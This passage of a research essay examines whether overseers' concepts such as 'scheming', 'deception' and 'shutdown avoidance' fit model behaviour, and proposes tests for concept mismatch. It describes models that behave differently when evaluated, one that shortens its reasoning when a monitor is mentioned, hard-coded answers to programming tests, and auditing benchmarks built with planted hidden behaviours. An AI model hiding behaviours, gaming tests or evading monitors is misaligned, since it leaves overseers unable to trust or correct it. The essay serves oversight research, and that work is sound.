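Overseers also use their own concepts when they describe what a model has done. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, her trainers took this as a new phrase without checking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and analysed all of his own chimpanzee's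 sessions and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues mainly criticise the standard of evidence, but they also object to words such as "know", "pretend" and "willing". *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, one of the studies they criticise, showed models a transcript and asked whether it came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues argue that calling this knowledge confuses sorting transcripts with knowing one's own situation. An image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing where its computer is. Later results from o3 support the distinction, since its written evaluation awareness rose tenfold while its ability to sort transcripts hardly changed.

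They make a similar point about shutdown. A prompt might tell a model to finish a set of maths problems no matter what and then to shut itself down, and the model might sometimes carry on. Researchers may call this "shutdown avoidance". But a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might follow its instructions just as inconsistently. If it did, the behaviour would depend on whether the instructions were clear or conflicting, and "shutdown" would be the wrong concept. This result can't be assumed in advance, because a model might be inconsistent about desserts and still treat shutdown differently.

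One researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers accepted much of this, including the need for better controls, but strongly rejected the advice on language, arguing that without words for beliefs and goals, papers would be harder to read and no more scientific. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor playing a villain, whose own desires can't be inferred from the role. The researcher replied that this comparison supports the ordinary vocabulary, because users deal with the character, and the character has beliefs and desires. Another reply pointed out that deception can't be defined without beliefs, since it means trying to make someone believe what one doesn't believe oneself.

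The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Summerfield and colleagues accept that mental terms can belong in a reasonable description. They ask for evidence that a "deceptive" model privately has an accurate view of the facts. I find the defence of mental language persuasive, but it doesn't establish which mental term is right. "It believes it is being tested" and "it expects a grader to check this" both describe a character's beliefs, but they predict different behaviour when a real customer's work will be graded. Neutral language wouldn't help much either, because "following instructions" is also an overseer's concept, and a model may differ on what counts as an instruction.

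### Why these cases don't give a rate

The case of o3 shows that mismatches occur in frontier models and can affect a measurement that safety decisions depend on, but it doesn't show how often they occur. The percentages in this research, such as 20.6% or 0.01%, measure how often a model's reasoning fits a category an overseer has already defined, so they don't capture how often those categories fail to fit.

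Estimating that would require checking a list of concepts chosen in advance and reporting the matches as well as the mismatches. The cases we have are the ones that caught a researcher's attention. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked closely at five tests, chosen at first for technical reasons, and found both the new category and the odd words by reading them. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that the initial explanations for the rise in evaluation awareness didn't seem particularly salient to the model, which repeatedly went through nearly every plausible interpretation. A reader who expects to find a certain belief in reasoning like that will usually find a passage that expresses it.

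Researchers may have missed few mismatches or many. They are most likely to miss one when the model uses a familiar word in a plausible sentence, or when it writes nothing. The problem of unwritten reasoning is getting worse. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and that in one test, mentioning a monitor could make Astra shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

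## How to test for a mismatch

An evaluator who has chosen a list of concepts in advance can run the same tests on each one. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

| Step | Catches misapplication | Catches a shifted boundary | Catches a missing term | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the tool against its own definition | Yes | No | No | A few hundred human judgements |
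| 2. Rival vocabulary | No | Yes | Only if someone supplies the term | An idea, and a few hundred texts written to test it |
| 3. Measurement invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answers from many models or many people |
| 4. Residual prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Activations, an SAE and thousands of recorded decisions |
| 5. Model comparison | No | Sometimes | Yes | Training on about 100 million pairs of activations |
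| 6. Planted distinctions | No | Estimates how often the tools miss it | Estimates how often the tools miss it | Training dozens of models |

Steps 3 and 4 can detect all three failures but can't distinguish between them, which is why step 1 comes first. A judge that applies "deception" carelessly will also predict the subject model's behaviour badly, and an evaluator who hasn't checked for carelessness may mistake the poor predictions for evidence of a mismatch.

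In step 1, people apply the tool's written definition to new inputs and compare their answers with the tool's. The main checks, described in earlier sections, are invariance and sensitivity to edits for a judge, control tasks and headroom for a probe, and hard negatives and a random-weight network for feature labels.

### Rival vocabulary

The second step is to state another concept that could explain the same results and find inputs that fit only one of the two concepts. In the invented example from the first section, a feature labelled "someone makes a false statement" responded only to lies told for money. Those ten texts don't rule out that the feature responds to exploiting people for money, whether or not anyone lies.

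To test for a mismatch, an evaluator writes 50 texts for each combination of exploitation and false statements. For example, a loan contract that openly charges a desperate borrower 400% interest is exploitative but contains no false statement, while an insincere compliment about a haircut is false but not exploitative. The evaluator records whether the feature is active on each text, then asks the subject model to help write something similar and counts refusals.

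| | Exploitation | No exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Active on 46, refused 40 | Active on 9, refused 14 |
| No false statement | Active on 38, refused 31 | Active on 3, refused 2 |

In the top-left and bottom-right cells, both concepts make the same prediction about the feature, and both are right on 93 of 100 texts. In the other two cells, their predictions differ, and the original label is right on 21 texts (9 + 12) and the rival on 79 (38 + 41). For refusals, the figures are 33 and 67, so the rival's lead is smaller. False statements raise the number of refusals in both columns, which suggests that the model's decision depends on both concepts.

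A random sample of ordinary text could easily miss this. If only 2% of texts fell in the two cells where the labels disagree, the original label would be right about 91.6% of the time and the rival about 92.7%. So the evaluator has to write texts on which the labels disagree, or search for them.

The evaluator can test whether the feature contributes to the refusals by copying its value from the loan contract into the haircut text and checking whether the model refuses more often. Even a clear effect can be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which such an edit changed the answer by activating a normally dormant component, so it revealed nothing about how the model usually decides. In tests with known concepts, *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that steering one concept also shifted others in every SAE it examined. The evaluator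 should therefore use naturally occurring values and check whether the edit also changed neighbouring concepts.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) ran a test of this kind on personality questionnaires in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. The original concept was a trait such as neuroticism, and the rival was response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. A neurotic respondent and one who agrees with everything both give "I worry about things" a high rating, but only the one who agrees with everything also agrees with "I keep my cool", so that item can separate the trait from the bias.

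Let F be a respondent's average rating on the first kind of item and R the average on the second, on a scale from 1 to 5. Then

trait = 3 + (F − R)/2  and  bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

The first kind of item alone can't distinguish between two respondents who both have F = 4. If one has R = 2 and the other has R = 4, the first has a trait score of 4 and no bias, while the second has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

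Among 20,993 people, F and R correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82 on the five traits, as expected if the traits drive the answers. Among 56 language models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Most of the models were open, with at most 70 billion parameters, and the ten proprietary models were less biased. The result concerns differences between models, so a single model could still have stable traits that these questionnaires measure badly.

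### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a general test for whether a questionnaire works the same way in two populations. It doesn't require a rival concept. In the usual model, a respondent's answer to item j is

xⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼ·T + error

Here T is the respondent's level of the trait, λⱼ is how strongly the item depends on it, and τⱼ is the expected answer when T is zero. Invariance has three levels:

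- *Configural*: the same items group together in both populations.
- *Metric*: the values of λ are also equal, so each item depends on the trait equally strongly.
- *Scalar*: the values of τ are equal too, so people and models with the same level of the trait give the same answers on average.

Researchers fit the model with these values free to differ between the populations, then force them equal one level at a time. If the fit gets much worse, invariance fails at that level. A common rule, from Cheung and Rensvold, is to reject invariance if the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, drops by more than 0.01. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that researchers can't compare average scores across groups without scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ratings on an ordered scale.

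The same test could apply to an oversight rubric. Petri's sample rubric for power-seeking makes sense as one score only if resistance to shutdown and requests for additional access tend to occur together. If they do in one group of models but not in another, the same score means different things in the two groups.

So far, language models have mostly failed such tests on human questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes a study by Dorner and colleagues (2023), who gave a personality questionnaire to three models. The items didn't group together as they do in people, and the models tended to agree with opposite statements. Cronbach's α, the standard measure of whether items go together, still looked acceptable in some cases.

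In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer as those people. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of the models matched the human grouping of items no better than expected if the items were shuffled. The models' answers were also more uniform than people's, and the paper warns that overly coherent answers inflate reliability statistics. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat consistent rubric scores as evidence that the rubric fits the model.

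Researchers can also look for structure in models' answers without starting from a human one. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) did this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires, and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variation between models. Such a component could be a distinction that the questionnaires weren't designed to measure, but given Meyer and colleagues' result, researchers should first rule out response bias.

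For judges, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) comes close to an invariance test. It fits the same model separately to human and LLM ratings of summaries:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

θ is the summary's quality, ρ the rater's strictness, δ the difficulty of scoring well on a dimension such as fluency, and τ the difficulty of moving up from c to c + 1. This separates general strictness from disagreement about a concept. A judge that is harsh about everything has a high ρ. If LLM raters find high scores harder to give on one dimension than people do, relative to the other dimensions, they may be applying that concept differently.

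Failing the test doesn't prove a mismatch. *A validity-guided workflow* notes that a poor fit may come from the method, such as the answer format, rather than the absence of the trait. Strict invariance may also be too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that a widely used index of human values fails the test across countries, and that the index's creator rejects the strict requirement. Differences between human populations should therefore serve as a baseline. If a model differs from Lithuanians no more than Swedes do, there is little cause for concern. The test also needs many respondents. If the respondents are different models, the test shows how a rubric works across models and may reveal little about the one under study.

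### Residual prediction

An evaluator with access to activations can check whether the overseer's labels leave out something that matters to behaviour. The evaluator first predicts the subject model's decisions from the labels alone. The evaluator then adds features that a method such as an SAE found without labels, and checks whether predictions on new inputs improve more than they do with shuffled features.

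In the invented example, someone who knows only whether a text contains a false statement can correctly guess in 121 of 200 cases (60.5%) whether the model refuses. A feature that marked exploitation perfectly would raise this to 155 cases (77.5%), even if nobody had thought of exploitation.

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) developed a related test for contradictions between named concepts. They imagine someone who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But going down into the ocean brings the navigator closer to both, which they can't explain without the concept of depth.

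More generally, two named concepts and an unnamed feature conflict if the sign of the relationship between the concepts differs from the product of the signs of their relationships with the feature. Here the two distances are negatively related to each other, but each is also negatively related to depth, so the product is positive.

The researchers measured these relationships by giving more weight to directions that affect the prediction. In 600 simulated datasets, the conflict score was higher when they planted a conflicting concept, but ordinary similarity between directions didn't reliably detect the conflict. They also predicted sarcasm in 28,000 headlines from positive and negative sentiment, with and without a third concept, the intensity of the sentiment. The conflict score was higher when they left intensity out. They found the same pattern when distinguishing gulls from terns in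 photographs, though both differences were only just significant (p = 0.049).

This is a promising start, but the researchers chose triples they already knew conflicted. They also used small embedding models and predicted labels for headlines and birds, whereas an overseer would need to predict a language model's own decisions.

Their theory identifies a case that the residual test would miss. For a simple linear model, they derive the best accuracy that the named concepts allow:

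accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(√(S/N))/π

S is the variation in the outcome that the named concepts can predict, and N is the rest. If S = N, accuracy is 75%, and if S = 3N, it is about 83%. If a missing concept correlates closely with the named ones, its effect can count toward S instead of N. Leaving it out then lowers accuracy by almost nothing until the model is given inputs where the correlation no longer holds. The evaluator should therefore include unusual inputs, such as the loan contract.

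The form of the labels matters too, and plain yes-or-no labels from people are safer than a model's concept scores. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) studied models that identify birds through named concepts, such as wing colour. The reported accuracies of these models are typically over 70%, but classifiers that received only the correct concept labels reached about 37%, so the models' concept scores must carry information beyond the concepts they name. If an evaluator used such scores as the overseer's labels, the residual would look small even though the named concepts leave out a great deal.

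A large residual can also have a mundane explanation. Refusals may depend on a text's length or language, which a rubric for deception would not include. The evaluator can add such properties to the labels first, then test the remaining features by intervention.

### Comparing two models

When residuals are large, the evaluator has thousands of features to sort through. Comparing the subject model with another model can narrow the search, especially if the other is an earlier version that people have already studied.

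A *crosscoder* is an SAE for two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text and produces one set of features, but each feature i has two directions, dᵢᴬ for rebuilding model A's activation and dᵢᴮ for rebuilding model B's. Their lengths show which model the feature belongs to:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A feature with a value near 1 matters only in model A, one near 0 matters only in model B, and one near 0.5 is shared by both. Training favours shared features because they reduce the error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved some features for each model. In a simulation with known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts that only one model had but usually also produced more false positives.

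They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions among those reserved for Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism among those reserved for Llama. Strengthening either feature changed the answers of the model it was reserved for but had almost no effect on the other model. In a second comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

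One of their features clearly shows a shifted boundary. Its automatic label described it as a general "OpenAI" feature, but strengthening the feature made the model claim to be ChatGPT.

These successes are a small selection. Most of the reserved features showed no meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones appeared in only some training runs. The researchers also began by choosing features whose automatic labels looked concerning, so they would probably have missed a distinction without a good label.

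Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that an "exclusive" feature, such as one found only in Qwen, doesn't mean that Llama lacks the concept, since Llama may represent it in another way. According to Barez and colleagues, one common training penalty can make a feature look new when it isn't, and current methods can't tell a new feature from an old one whose direction has rotated during fine-tuning. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found many "shared" features with nearly unrelated directions in the two models, and a few with opposite ones. That may be harmless, because nothing makes separately trained models store a concept in the same direction, but it means that the "shared" label also needs testing.

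Other methods describe the differences in words. Barez and colleagues cite work by Kempf and colleagues (2026) in which a language model reads two models' answers to the same prompts and proposes differences, which requires no access to activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activation from a fine-tuned model's and had a natural language autoencoder describe the result. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models that were hiding one, though a secret word is an easy target for a method that answers in words. For models with emergent misalignment, the method did better than a baseline without access to activations but worse than the best existing methods.

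Comparing a judge with the subject model would bear directly on oversight. Features that matter only in the subject model might reflect distinctions that the judge can't make.

### Planted distinctions

If all these tests find nothing, the evaluator needs to know how often they detect a mismatch when one exists. Measuring this requires a model with a known mismatch.

An evaluator can build a test case by using a small random network to divide a collection of texts into two groups, then training the subject model to behave differently on each. The evaluator knows the exact boundary between the groups, but it has no short description in English. The evaluator checks that the model sorts new texts correctly, then runs the tools on it. A tool succeeds if someone who has read only its output can sort new texts the same way. Repeating the experiment with a distinction that has an ordinary name,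 such as whether a text mentions food, shows how much of the failure rate comes from the missing word.

Existing auditing benchmarks come close to testing for a mismatch, but the behaviours they plant all have ordinary names. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia, and not to confess it. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

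With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had another model write many openings for the subject model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs helped little overall. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest.

In one case, some of the models became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of their conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy, a more familiar term, and guessed wrong.

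Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training more closely in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions, in models with about a billion parameters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the habit appeared about equally often. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models trained to imitate them. A recovery rate from one kind of planting therefore can't be taken as the rate for models whose distinctions arose in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which scores tools by how much they help an agent predict behaviour, acknowledges the same uncertainty.

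Even a rough recovery rate helps an evaluator interpret a negative result. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a concept is mismatched, and the tests never raise false alarms. If the tests detect 90% of planted mismatches, finding nothing lowers that chance to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If they detect 20%, finding nothing lowers it only to 0.40/0.90, or about 44%.

### Someone has to recognise the alternative

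All of these tests depend on someone proposing or recognising the alternative concept. The rival-vocabulary test can't begin until someone proposes one. Invariance tests, residuals and crosscoders can signal a possible mismatch without a proposal, but the evaluator still has to work out what the badly fitting item or unnamed feature responds to. In planted tests, the designer supplies the alternative, so the results cover only the kinds of distinction that people think of planting.

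Sheshadri and colleagues found that coming up with the right hypothesis was hard in practice, even for behaviours with ordinary names, although checking one was easy. When the agent investigated models that hard-coded answers to programming tests, it saw SAE features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. It still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

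Language models can propose many alternatives to the original label with little effort, and the evaluator can discard those that predict no better. But a model trained on human text will tend to suggest concepts that people already have. Barez and colleagues also point out that several descriptions can fit the same behaviour equally well, so there may be more than one good answer.

People may be able to recognise a concept without having a name for it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value for any input is some function of the machine. A person has learned the concept if they can predict that value for new inputs. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles learned roughly this way. Once someone can sort new cases correctly, they can coin a word for the concept and test explanations of it,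 for example with plug-in evaluation.

If nobody can learn to sort the cases, the evaluator can still use the unnamed feature as a warning signal and report how much it improves predictions of the model's behaviour.
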